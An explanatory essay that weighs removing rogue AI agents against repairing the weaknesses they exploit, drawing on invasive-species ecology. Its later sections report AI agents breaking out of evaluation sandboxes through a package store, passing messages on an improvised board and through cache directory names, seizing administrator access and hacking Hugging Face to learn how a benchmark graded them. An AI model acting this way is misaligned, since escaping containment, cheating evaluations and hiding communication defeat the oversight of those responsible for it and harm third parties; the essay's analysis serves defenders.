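# Removing rogue AI agents versus repairing the weaknesses they exploit

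## What would "removing the invader" and "restoring the habitat" mean for rogue AI?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers or networks outside the control of the people responsible for it. Defenders can find running agents and shut them down, delete them or disconnect them. They can also repair the weaknesses that agents exploit, such as unpatched servers, leaked passwords, brittle infrastructure and institutions too weak to catch fraud. Almost all defenders will do some of both, but those with limited budgets have to decide how much of each to do, because tracing intruders takes engineers' time away from patching.

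People who manage land face a similar choice with invasive species, which are species that people have brought to new places, where they spread and do harm. The obvious response is to pull them up or poison them. The native species sometimes then recover, but in other cases they don't, because the habitat damage that let the invader in was also hurting them and is still there. It is unclear whether removing rogue AI agents would fall short in the same way, by leaving the weaknesses they exploit in place.

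### Drivers, passengers and back-seat drivers

Ecologists sort invaders by whether they cause the decline around them. MacDougall and Turkington, who ran an experiment in a degraded ecosystem, introduced the terms "driver" and "passenger" in 2005. Mealor (2015), writing for Wyoming ranchers in *Invasive Species*, explains that a driver causes the decline, while a passenger thrives because of some other change, such as pollution or bad grazing, which is what harms the native species.

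Invasive ants include both drivers and passengers. Argentine ants behave like drivers, according to *Odorous House Ants (Tapinoma sessile) as Back-Seat Drivers of Localized Ant Decline*, because they have invaded diverse, undisturbed habitats. Some ecologists class the red imported fire ant as a passenger. Its presence cut the abundance of native ants by 90% and the number of species by 70%, but only on ground that people had already disturbed. In *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations*, Tschinkel and King (2013) returned to a Florida pine plantation after 25 years and found that fire ants had declined steeply as the site recovered. Most of the remaining colonies were along vehicle tracks. They also found that most mature colonies in experimental plots in native groundcover had disappeared within six years.

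Many invaders fit neither description well. Mealor credits J. T. Bauer (2012) with another model, the back-seat driver, a species that needs or benefits from earlier damage to get in and then does harm of its own. Cheatgrass, a Eurasian annual, seems to fit. *Synergy between roads and disturbance favour Bromus tectorum L. invasion* (Speziale, di Virgilio and colleagues, 2018) found that roads and disturbance together help it spread in Patagonia. Once cheatgrass has settled, its dead stems dry in place and catch fire easily, and the fires open the ground to more cheatgrass. *Taxonomic Description of Stenodiplosis tectori*, a paper on an insect that attacks the grass's seeds, reports that land under cheatgrass in the western United States has burned two to four times as often as the native vegetation of the Great Basin since 1980.

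What removal achieves depends on whether the invader is a driver, a passenger or a back-seat driver. *A Long-Term Experimental Case Study of the Ecological Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness* of weed control in an Australian national park explains that an ecosystem can recover when a driver is removed, but not when a passenger is, so in the second case money is probably better spent on the underlying change. Removal also frees light, water and nutrients that the same invader or a new one can use to establish itself, which ecologists call reinvasion. For a back-seat driver, neither removal nor repair seems to be enough alone.

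The difference between drivers and passengers is one of degree. *Invasive Impatiens glandulifera*, a study of an invasive balsam, places them at the ends of a continuum, with back-seat drivers in between. The choice of label can still affect spending before anyone has checked whether the label is right. In an experiment by Hart and Larson that Mealor describes, more than 400 undergraduates read about invasive plants. Those who read a "driver" description perceived more risk and were readier to act than those who read about the same species described as passengers.

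### What counts as a rogue AI agent

Some people dislike the word "rogue", with reason. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who said of one case involving Anthropic's models that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." The definition used here depends on control, not motive. An agent that attacks a stranger's server because of a badly set up test still counts as rogue if the people running the test had lost control of what it was doing. A hacking agent that obeys a criminal does not, although many of the same repairs would stop it.

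A rogue AI population is many running copies of such agents that can make or launch further copies. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts active AI systems, not machines or processes. A stolen model on a disk does not count until it runs and can help to add others, and a controller and its subagents count as one when they act as one system. The paper's definition is slightly wider than the one above because it lets a population grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running. Agents could also expand the population by stealing the keys to a paid AI service, breaking into computers and running a freely downloadable model there, or copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server.

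A population of rogue agents grows only while additions exceed losses. In Crawley and Tanaka's account, agents are lost when they run out of computing budget, lose access, or are detected and shut down. Removal therefore increases losses, while most repairs reduce additions.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut, who has co-written tests of whether AI models can replicate themselves, separates four kinds of activity that headlines conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to somebody's system, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which operators run the agent. In a full escape, an agent or its copies would go on running where the developer could not stop them. In insider infiltration, an AI system would work against an organisation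 from a trusted position inside it.

By October 2026, when Sourbut wrote, breaking in and breaking out had both happened. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. The best-known case involved both a break-out and a break-in. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). In August, the news site Transformer noted in *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* that every incident reported up to then had occurred during tests of hacking ability, and that only the Hugging Face hack involved an AI breaking out.

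The known incidents resemble an invasive species caught at the port more than one that has already spread. No defender is known to have faced an established rogue AI population, so claims about how well removal would work against one have to rest on theory, experiments and comparisons with other things that spread through computers.

### Matching the terms

The table below pairs the ecological terms with their counterparts in rogue AI. The pairings are inferred from two separate literatures, and some fit better than others.

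| In ecology | For rogue AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Invader | A rogue AI agent or population | Agents can plan and can share discoveries |
| Habitat | What agents need or exploit: usable hosts, credentials, money, fragile infrastructure, weak institutions | People built it and can change it |
| Native species | The human activities and institutions at risk, such as hospitals, payment systems and software projects | They seldom compete with agents for the same space |
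| Removal | Finding agents and shutting down, deleting or disconnecting them | A stored copy of the model can restart the population, much as buried seeds can |
| Restoration | Repairing the habitat, through hardening and resilience | Many systems have no healthy past state to return to |
| Reinvasion | The return of an agent, or the arrival of another, after removal | Software can return much faster than a plant |
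| Border control | Source control: stopping rogue agents from arising or escaping | The border often runs through an AI company's own network |

A host here is any computer that an agent runs or could run on, and a credential is a password or digital key that gives access to an account or machine.

The comparison is weakest in the row for native species. In a meadow, native plants occupy the ground that a weed would need, so bringing them back can be both the goal and part of the defence. But a hospital that recovers quickly from an attack does nothing to keep agents out of a neighbouring server. For rogue AI, restoring services and keeping agents out are therefore separate jobs, whereas a land manager can sometimes do both by sowing native plants.

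Hardening is meant to limit the spread of rogue agents by reducing the number of hosts and accounts they can take or rent. Examples include patching servers, replacing default passwords, and checking who is renting large blocks of cloud computers. Much of this is ordinary security work. Sourbut observes that much of cyberdefence consists of finding vulnerabilities at least as soon as attackers do, and patching them.

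Resilience reduces the harm when agents do get in. For example, a hospital can keep offline backups and be ready to run for a week on paper, and a bank can hold a large transfer until a second person confirms it by telephone. These measures don't deny agents a place to run. The hospital's computers may be as easy to take over as before, and an agent could still use them to attack somebody else. A well-hardened hospital with no backups is harder to break into, but a single agent that gets through could do it serious harm. Money for "fixing the underlying weakness" can therefore reduce spread, harm, or some of each, and a budget is hard to judge unless it specifies which.

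Source control is separate from both removal and restoration because it acts before there is a rogue agent to remove or keep out. It includes training models that do not try to escape, sealing the environments where companies test them, and protecting the weights from theft. Crawley and Tanaka propose a similar approach called "population pacing", in which developers would deploy larger groups of agents only gradually, in controlled environments, while measuring how hacking ability grows with group size.

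Much of the argument over the 2026 incidents is also about source control. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, meaning that the agents pursue aims their makers did not intend, while security practitioners have largely seen companies that skipped basic precautions. Although this split resembles the driver and passenger dispute, with one camp locating the trouble in the invader and the other in the conditions around it, the security camp mostly has in mind precautions that AI companies should have taken around their own agents. Agreeing with that criticism doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether the rest of the world should spend its money on hunting agents or on patching servers.

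The response to the Hugging Face incident falls into several of these categories. Bloch (2026), in a law firm's note on the incident, reports that the models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face's security team then detected and stopped the intrusion, and Hugging Face and OpenAI began to fix the flaws together. Stopping the intrusion was removal, fixing Hugging Face's servers is hardening, and fixing OpenAI's test environment is source control, even if the engineers do much the same work in both places.

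### Measures that do two jobs

Some measures count as both removal and hardening. Revoking a stolen credential is the clearest example, since it locks out the agent using the credential and blocks the way it got in. A workable test is whether the measure would also hinder an agent that has not arrived yet. If the careless script that leaked the credential will soon leak a new one, revocation is little more than removal, and the defender would also have to fix the script for the response to include hardening.

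By the same test, wiping a server removes the agent, but reinstalling the same flawed software restores the weakness. A cloud company's identity checks count as hardening when applied to new customers and as removal when applied to accounts that agents already hold. Monitoring is harder to classify because it supports both removal and resilience. Removal cannot begin without it, and early warning shortens the time in which an intruder can do damage. Monitoring may also be the scarcer resource at the moment. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked things down after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind.

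An episode inside OpenAI shows why the distinction matters. According to the security firm CovertSwarm, agents on separate tasks had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. OpenAI revoked credentials, deleted the messages and rebuilt the service. Within days the agents were communicating through directory names in a cache they could reach. OpenAI's response combined removal with repair, but the repair closed only the channel the company knew about. The broader weakness remained, because agents that were supposed to be separate could still write where others could read. An ecologist would recognise the pattern, though one episode in one company's network is little evidence of how often it would recur elsewhere.

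### Earlier comparisons between AI and invasive species

Others have already compared AI to an invasive species. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that a dangerous AI agent is better thought of as selfish or like an invasive species than as an "idiot savant." Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar comparison in 2026 for AI systems that can evolve, as TechRadar reported in *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. Not everyone accepts the biological comparison. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites M. Boudry's "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat."

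An opinion piece in GeekWire leans towards restoring the habitat. It compares the arrival of AI in everyday work to an invasion that spreads one deployment at a time, through routes nobody watches. It argues for regulating the conditions that determine whether a whole system recovers, rather than inspecting individual organisms. However, the piece is about ordinary business software, not rogue agents.

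The fullest treatment is an essay by Sourbut on a trip to Australia. Farmers there imported about a hundred toads to eat the beetles that were ruining their sugarcane. The toads could not climb to the beetles, but they bred prolifically, poisoned native predators, and have withstood every attempt to push them back. None of the introduced species on Sourbut's list has been brought back under control, though Sourbut notes one success elsewhere on the continent in a footnote, a moth that keeps the prickly pear cactus in check. For AI, Sourbut recommends avoiding systems that can replicate even semi-autonomously, because a single accident might be impossible to reverse.

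That is a strong argument for source control, but it helps a defender less once the accident has happened. Australia's record suggests that removal is hard. That doesn't prove repair would have worked better, since cane toads might have spread through healthy habitat too. Neither Sourbut nor the other writers who have drawn the comparison weigh removal against repair.

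## When does removing an invasive species bring native species back?

A meadow full of invasive grass looks much the same whether the grass pushed the native plants out or moved in after something else had killed them. In *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005) thought that ecologists had been too quick to assume that the invader was to blame. They argued that much of the case against invaders rested on the fact that native species are scarce where invaders dominate. But habitat damage can produce the same correlation.

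A survey of rare plants across New England linked their decline to habitat disturbance and the way people managed the sites. Invasive species tended to occur under the same conditions, but their presence alone did not explain the decline. Native freshwater mussels in the United States were already disappearing from many places when the zebra mussel arrived, after decades of overharvesting, pollution and habitat damage. Many people blame the zebra mussel for wiping them out, but it is hard to know how much it would have harmed healthy populations.

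Removing an invasive species can help show whether it is a driver of native species' decline or only a passenger, since the natives should recover only if it is a driver. If the invader and the damaged habitat are both doing harm, some native species should recover while others don't.

### The oak savanna experiment

MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are Invasive Species the Drivers or Passengers of Change in Degraded Ecosystems?*, ran this test in an 18-hectare preserve of Garry oak savanna, a grassland with scattered oaks, near Duncan on Vancouver Island in western Canada. Didham and colleagues report that only 1–5% of the original habitat is left in the region. The preserve had not burned for more than 150 years. MacDougall (2002), in *Invasive perennial grasses in Quercus garryana meadows of southwestern British Columbia*, had counted 80 plant species in the study area, 39 of them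 non-native. Two invasive grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, made up about 80% of the plant cover.

Invasive grasses seemed a likely cause of the native plants' decline. In 2004 the University of British Columbia quoted MacDougall as saying that these grasses and other introduced species had "choked out the native plants."

In the three-year experiment, the researchers mowed some plots, pulled the two grasses out of others by the roots, and left control plots alone. They did this on deep and shallow soil and at different times of year. They also sowed seeds, since a plant can be missing from a plot because it can't grow there or because none of its seeds have landed there.

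Removing the grasses was the easy part. MacDougall and Turkington (2007), in *Does the type of disturbance matter when restoring disturbance-dependent grasslands?*, report that summer treatments at the reserve reduced each grass to less than 2.5% of the cover, while Kentucky bluegrass still covered about half of the untreated deep-soil plots.

Native plants did not regain their dominance, though. Of 79 species in the 2005 experiment, 36 did not respond or declined once the grasses were gone. Most of the growth that replaced the grasses came from native forbs (broad-leaved flowering plants) already established in the plots. Hardly any new perennials, native or exotic, colonized the plots within the three years.

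The sown seeds help explain why. Some native seedlings survived even under thick grass in the control plots, and more survived where the researchers had removed the grass. So some of these species were rare partly because their seeds weren't arriving, which weeding doesn't fix. Competition from the grass made the seed shortage worse, since crowded plants reproduce less.

The results also gave some support to the driver model. Many native and exotic species grew or reproduced better after the mowing and weeding. Common camas, a native bulb, produced more flower heads in weeded plots on shallow soil. The treatments let in light and exposed bare ground but left soil moisture and nitrogen unchanged, so the grasses had probably been suppressing other plants mainly by shading and smothering them.

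MacDougall and Turkington nevertheless judged the grasses to be passengers, partly because of which species gained. If the grasses had been outcompeting other plants for resources, the plants most like them should have benefited most from their removal. Instead, forbs and woody plants gained most. The researchers concluded that the long absence of fire had done more than competition to determine which plants were common. The argument is indirect, because a three-year experiment can't reproduce the 150 years in which the fires stopped and the grasses spread.

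The 2007 paper did include burning, and over four years, fire, cutting with raking, and selective weeding were about equally good at suppressing the grasses and helping native plants. This suggests that the savanna had been missing regular disturbance of some kind, and that mowing can replace at least some of the effects of fire. Native plants gained more on the shallow soil, perhaps because more native species had survived there. But the shallow soil also had exotic species that had been rare, and MacDougall and Turkington reported in a conference abstract that these multiplied after mowing or burning.

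The grasses also helped by keeping woody plants down. Without them, the open savanna might have turned into woodland full of exotic species. Native grasses could presumably do the same, but their seeds don't spread as well.

Didham and colleagues thought all this fitted an "interacting drivers" account better than a strict passenger model. They also noted that any experiment of this type can make a driver look like a passenger, because an invader can change a place so much, for instance by altering how often fires occur, that the native species stay away even after it is removed. For someone deciding what to do next, the difference may not matter much, because removing the weed isn't enough in either case.

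Nobody had yet investigated whether deer were also holding back native plants in these meadows. Deer had become more common in the region as people hunted less, wiped out predators and broke up the habitat. Gonzales and Arcese (2008), in *Herbivory More Limiting Than Competition on Early and Established Native Plants*, ran two experiments in similar meadows on Salt Spring Island, where non-native plants made up 76% of the plant biomass. They fenced deer and sheep out of some plots, cut back the competing vegetation in others, did both in a third group, and left the rest untreated.

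Fencing helped the wild lilies already growing in the plots, both transplanted species, and four of the six species grown from seed. Cutting back competing plants measurably helped only yarrow. In the year after the main experiment ended, fenced plots averaged about 12 lily flowers, while open plots averaged fewer than one.

This was a weaker test of competition than MacDougall and Turkington's weeding, because Gonzales and Arcese left the roots of competing plants in the ground. They also thought their site might have thinner soil or heavier grazing than the meadows on Vancouver Island. Even so, a manager who spent the whole budget on weeding Gonzales and Arcese's site would have done nothing to stop deer from eating the plants that came up.

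### How often removal brings recovery

Generalising from a few oak meadows would be risky. In *When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?* (2018), Prior, Adams and colleagues reviewed 151 studies that tracked ecosystems after people removed an invader. In 31% of cases, the ecosystem didn't recover or the outcome was negative, such as an increase in other invasive species. The other 69% of outcomes were positive or mixed, so they can't all be counted as full recoveries.

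Recovery was more likely where people had disturbed the land relatively little and few other invaders were present. Animal populations and communities recovered more often than plant communities. Recovery was equally likely whether managers had eradicated the invader or only suppressed it by at least 90%. The condition of the site seems to matter more than removing the last few invaders, although those few can multiply again.

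The results for weeds are worse. *Secondary invasion* (Pearson, Ortega and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 studies of efforts to control exotic plants on land. Only 29% had measured the surrounding plants well enough to show whether other invaders had taken the weed's place, which ecologists call secondary invasion. In the 60 cases analysed, control strongly reduced the target weed. Native plants increased only weakly, while the average effect on other exotic plants was twice as large. Of the secondary invaders identified, 89% were already classed as noxious or invasive.

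Secondary invaders gained more where the target weed had declined more, and the choice of control method did not explain the differences. Pearson and colleagues therefore think the main cause is suppressing the target weed, which frees space for whatever can fill it fastest. They don't rule out other contributors, including side effects of the treatment and lasting changes that the target weed had made. They recommend planning for secondary invaders in advance and getting native plants into the gap quickly, which they say will require better replanting techniques than managers now have.

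Much of this research comes from small, short trials, but *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* (Valliere, Parra and Algiers, 2026) covers nearly 20 years of ordinary weed control in the Santa Monica Mountains, next to Los Angeles. Park staff had spent more than 7,000 hours treating 279 infestations. When the researchers went back in 2023, about 86% had shrunk and 23% were gone.

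Native plants covered slightly less ground at sites where the weed was gone than at sites where it persisted. They covered substantially more at sites where staff had also actively restored native vegetation. That is encouraging for restoration, but staff hadn't chosen those sites at random. Nobody had recorded native cover before the treatments began, so we can't tell how much any one site changed.

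In the same study, the sites with the most effective weed control had the most native species, though total native cover depended heavily on other factors. More treatments generally meant a bigger reduction in the weed. At some sites, however, more effort was associated with less success, and the researchers suggest that managers there may have fallen into "treatment traps", where they keep using a method that isn't working.

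Weeds were also harder to clear from land that had burned often. These hills had too much fire, unlike the oak savanna, which had too little. Damage to a habitat can therefore make the removal itself harder, whether or not native species return afterwards.

### Eradication on islands

The best evidence for removal comes from islands. *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (Jones, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 251 eradications of rats, goats, cats and other invasive mammals on 181 islands. It found that 236 native animal species, in 596 populations, had benefited. Only eight populations had been harmed and had not recovered when last checked, and the researchers expected four of those to recover eventually. Four threatened species improved enough to move to a lower category of extinction risk.

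Some individual recoveries were large. After managers eradicated black rats from Anacapa Island in California, the hatching success of Scripps's murrelet, a small seabird, tripled. The Antiguan racer, then the world's rarest snake, survived on only one islet. Once the rats there were gone, its numbers grew 20-fold across four islands. On Hawadax Island in Alaska, 320 gulls died after eating poisoned bait or dead rats, but within a year of the eradication, counts of gulls and their nests had risen at least tenfold.

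Many populations recovered without further help. Jones and colleagues count 192 that were still on the island and grew, and another 123 that returned by themselves after dying out there. But 215 populations, more than a third of the total, came back only because people caught animals elsewhere and moved them to the islands once eradication had made them safe.

These figures are not a success rate. Jones and colleagues searched for reports of species that showed no response and found none, which they attributed to researchers' tendency not to publish null results. They also excluded islands that the invaders had recolonised. Their finding that few native populations suffered lasting harm is useful, but the 236 successes are not comparable with the 31% of failures in Prior and colleagues' review because the two figures measure different things.

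*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) compiled 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands since 1872. Of the completed attempts, 88% succeeded. That rate leaves out 167 cases in which the animals later came back, 135 of them involving rats. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 78%, still far above the 23% of weed infestations that crews had eradicated in the Santa Monica Mountains.

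The median successful rat eradication covered only about 10 hectares. Success was somewhat less common on inhabited islands, at 82%. In recent decades, managers have attempted eradications on larger islands and on more inhabited islands, and the success rate has not clearly dropped so far.

### Why islands and meadows differ

One reason for the difference is that rats and cats eat native animals, whereas an invasive grass mostly competes with its neighbours. The New York Times (2008) described an analysis by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines of all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species. Introduced predators were responsible for four-fifths of them, and there was little evidence that competition had caused any. "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Sax told the newspaper. A predator can wipe out the native animals in a habitat without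 damaging the habitat itself, so it is still suitable for them once the predator is gone. The analysis covered only vertebrates, so it is weaker evidence about plants.

Competitors can do serious harm too, but the harm may depend on what people have done to the habitat. In Hawaii, an invasive gecko caused a native gecko to decline by taking its food. Didham and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened only where human disturbance had clumped together the insects that both species eat. Removing the invader should help the native gecko there. Spreading the insects out again might also help, and it would protect against the next invasive gecko that feeds the same way.

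Removal also can't bring back a native species if no surviving population or seed can reach the site. Seabirds can fly back to an island, but Jones and colleagues note that they are unlikely to recolonise it unless there is another colony within 25 km. Plants depend on buried seeds or on seed from nearby plants. *Topsoil and Vegetation Dynamics 14 Years after Eucalyptus grandis Removal*, a 2023 study from South Africa, found that native species returned on their own to land cleared of eucalyptus, where natural vegetation nearby could supply seed.

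At the Farmington Bay wetland, by contrast, native cover stayed low through both growing seasons of a study called *Bet Hedging to Aid Seed-Based Wetland Restoration Under Hydrologic Extremes*, even though managers had been treating invasive reeds there for more than a decade. Dense reeds can block seeds from nearby native plants, and their dead litter can keep any seeds that do arrive from reaching the soil. Years of reeds had probably depleted the supply of native seed. The reeds had caused part of the damage, but removing them didn't repair that part.

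The sea also helps islands by slowing the next invader. Most mainland sites have no such barrier, so native plants may have to keep new invaders out. Halassy, Batáry and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism*, pooled the results of experiments in which researchers sowed native seed. They found that giving the natives a head start could reduce the performance of invasive plants by more than half. Native seedlings may do little to suppress a weed that has already filled the gap.

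It is difficult to say how much each of these advantages contributes, because islands tend to have several at once and nobody has run an experiment to separate their effects. The worst invaders on islands are often predators, the sea keeps out replacements, and relatively few people live on most of the islands where managers have attempted eradication.

Repairing the habitat doesn't reliably favour native species either. Dolan, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Native and Non‐Native Populations Respond Unevenly to River Barrier Removals*, reviewed 45 studies of rivers where people had removed dams, weirs and other barriers, or planned to. Reconnecting a river lets native fish reach their old spawning grounds, but it opens the same route to non-native species. Both native and non-native populations generally grew after the barriers were removed. The natives gained more overall, but the non-natives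 grew faster in the first few years. Where a dam holds back an aggressive invader, managers may need to deal with the invader before reconnecting the river.

Removing an invader should therefore restore the native species it was suppressing, as long as some of them survive nearby and nothing else is suppressing them. Rats were eating murrelet eggs on Anacapa, so more eggs hatched once the rats were gone. In the oak savanna, the grasses were crowding the camas, which flowered more once the grasses were removed. But the grasses weren't the main reason other native plants were missing, and three years of weeding did not bring those plants back.

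## Do rogue AI agents depend on weaknesses that are already there?

Sorting rogue AI agents into drivers, passengers and back-seat drivers means reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can rerun a security incident the way ecologists can pull up a weed and see what grows back. Most of the sorting can be done with two questions adapted from the ecologists' definitions.

| Spread test: would the agents have spread if the weakness had been absent? | Harm test: would the harm have occurred if the agents had been absent? | Type |
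|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Driver |
| No | Yes | Passenger |
| No | No | Back-seat driver |
| Yes | Yes | None of these, since the harm has another cause |

An ordinary outage is the clearest case of harm without rogue agents. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The damage was so broad because many services depended on a few suppliers. If rogue agents had been on some of the hospitals' computers that day, deleting them wouldn't have brought the hospitals back online, because the faulty update caused the outage.

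Pure passengers, invaders without which the same damage would still occur, are probably rarer in computing than in meadows. An overgrazed field loses native plants whether or not a weed arrives, while an unpatched server usually causes no harm until someone breaks in. But the intruder doesn't have to be an AI agent. If a criminal would have used the same leaked password a week later, removing the agents only delays the harm.

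The result of the spread test also depends on what counts as "the weakness". If only one particular flaw counts, agents may find another and so look like drivers. Counting any flaw would mean that agents always needed one, because all complex software has flaws. The test is most useful when the weakness is something defenders could realistically have fixed beforehand.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

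OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the trouble began in the spring, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents in training worked inside sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be sealed off. Many had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store that did. On May 12 an agent left a message in the store for other agents. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

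In late June, some of the agents using the store were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. On June 26, these agents gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

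The agents' traffic brought the store down on July 4. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. The repair seemed to hold at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

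OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what the agents did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board in the store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

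The agents found Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed online and combined these with flaws in how the company processed datasets. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that handle datasets. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents did less damage than that access would have allowed. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which seemed connected to the benchmark and a related benchmark. The agents also took credentials and some private code.

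The attack tailed off partly because the agents' runs were ending. Many stopped at the same time early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

The agents spread only in the sense that they gained access to more machines and their discoveries passed from one agent to another. OpenAI launched them, and they aren't reported to have copied themselves to new computers. The incident is therefore good evidence of how agents get into computer systems, but much weaker evidence of how a rogue population would grow.

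### What the companies removed and what they repaired

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes both removal and repair. The company cleared the attacker out of its clusters, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also closed the paths the agents had used to get in, tightened controls on what could run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

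OpenAI still hadn't connected the intrusion to its own agents when an alert on July 19 led it to agents that were attacking its internal systems. The next day, its staff matched credentials from that investigation to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reports that responders then shut down six software containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts.

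OpenAI also stopped ExploitGym. By July 23 it had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version that had been running with little traffic. The company took more than a week to find everything, even though it was searching its own network and had full authority over the machines.

OpenAI's repairs were broader than the ones in early July. It first blocked all outbound network access from the sandboxes, then removed the package store from that environment. It has since been adding independent network barriers and more monitoring. JFrog, the store's developer, also fixed its product for other customers. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

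In the July 19 attack, agents running on a different model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to become administrators again. If responders had shut down the first group of agents but left those keys in place, the next group would still have had an easier start. Cheatgrass similarly changes conditions in ways that help the plants that come after it.

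### Applying the two tests

The result of the spread test depends on which weakness we imagine removing. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the flaw it knew about, but the agents still got out, so they look like drivers if we consider only that flaw.

The answer changes if the sandbox has no route to the internet. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* quotes cybersecurity expert Junade Ali as saying that an offensive hacking agent's indirect access to the internet "allowed it to escape". The sequence of events supports him. On July 9 one agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It got through by going back to the package store. Without the store, it would probably have had to find a flaw in the network controls, and it is unclear whether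 it could have.

At Hugging Face, the agents relied on both exposed passwords and flaws in the company's software. Removing either weakness would have blocked the route they took, but hundreds of agents looking for another route might eventually have found one.

On the harm test, the answer is fairly clearly no, because the break-in would not have happened without the agents. Neither company describes another intruder using the same passwords and flaws that weekend. This isn't certain, since an ordinary criminal could eventually have found the same openings.

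The agents needed conditions that OpenAI and Hugging Face could have changed, but those conditions alone would not have caused the harm.

One of those conditions was in the test itself. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have been source control, and would probably have led many fewer agents to look for a way to cheat.

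### Negligence or capability?

Some security experts think the incident shows little more than carelessness. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax" and that the agents communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, called the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks.

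The missed warnings support them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5 and that evaluations continued each time. However, OpenAI's timeline suggests a short break after the July alert. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the company's handling "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

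OpenAI's own analysis also supports the case for negligence. The company says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight and has an interest in showing that it has fixed the problem. But if this is right, it could have stopped the attack with a kind of tool it was already using elsewhere.

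In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that developers can harden their sandboxes, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations they will keep looking for holes.

These views could both be right, because Misra and Guerrero-Saade are explaining a past event and Cotra is predicting future ones. OpenAI could have been negligent in July, and careful companies could still fail to contain stronger agents later. The failed repair in early July fits both accounts. Security experts can say that OpenAI should never have left the package store connected, and Cotra can say that blocking a known flaw contained the agents for less than a day once the evaluations resumed.

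Cotra's argument also doesn't favour removal over repair. Cotra proposes training models that are no longer motivated to cheat, under rules that apply to every developer, which is again source control. If agents become able to escape hardened sandboxes, they may be just as hard to find and shut down afterwards.

### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested AI agents that copy themselves. They built a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop one by patching the flaws it exploited. This worm used a freely downloadable language model, small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), to work out a separate attack for each machine.

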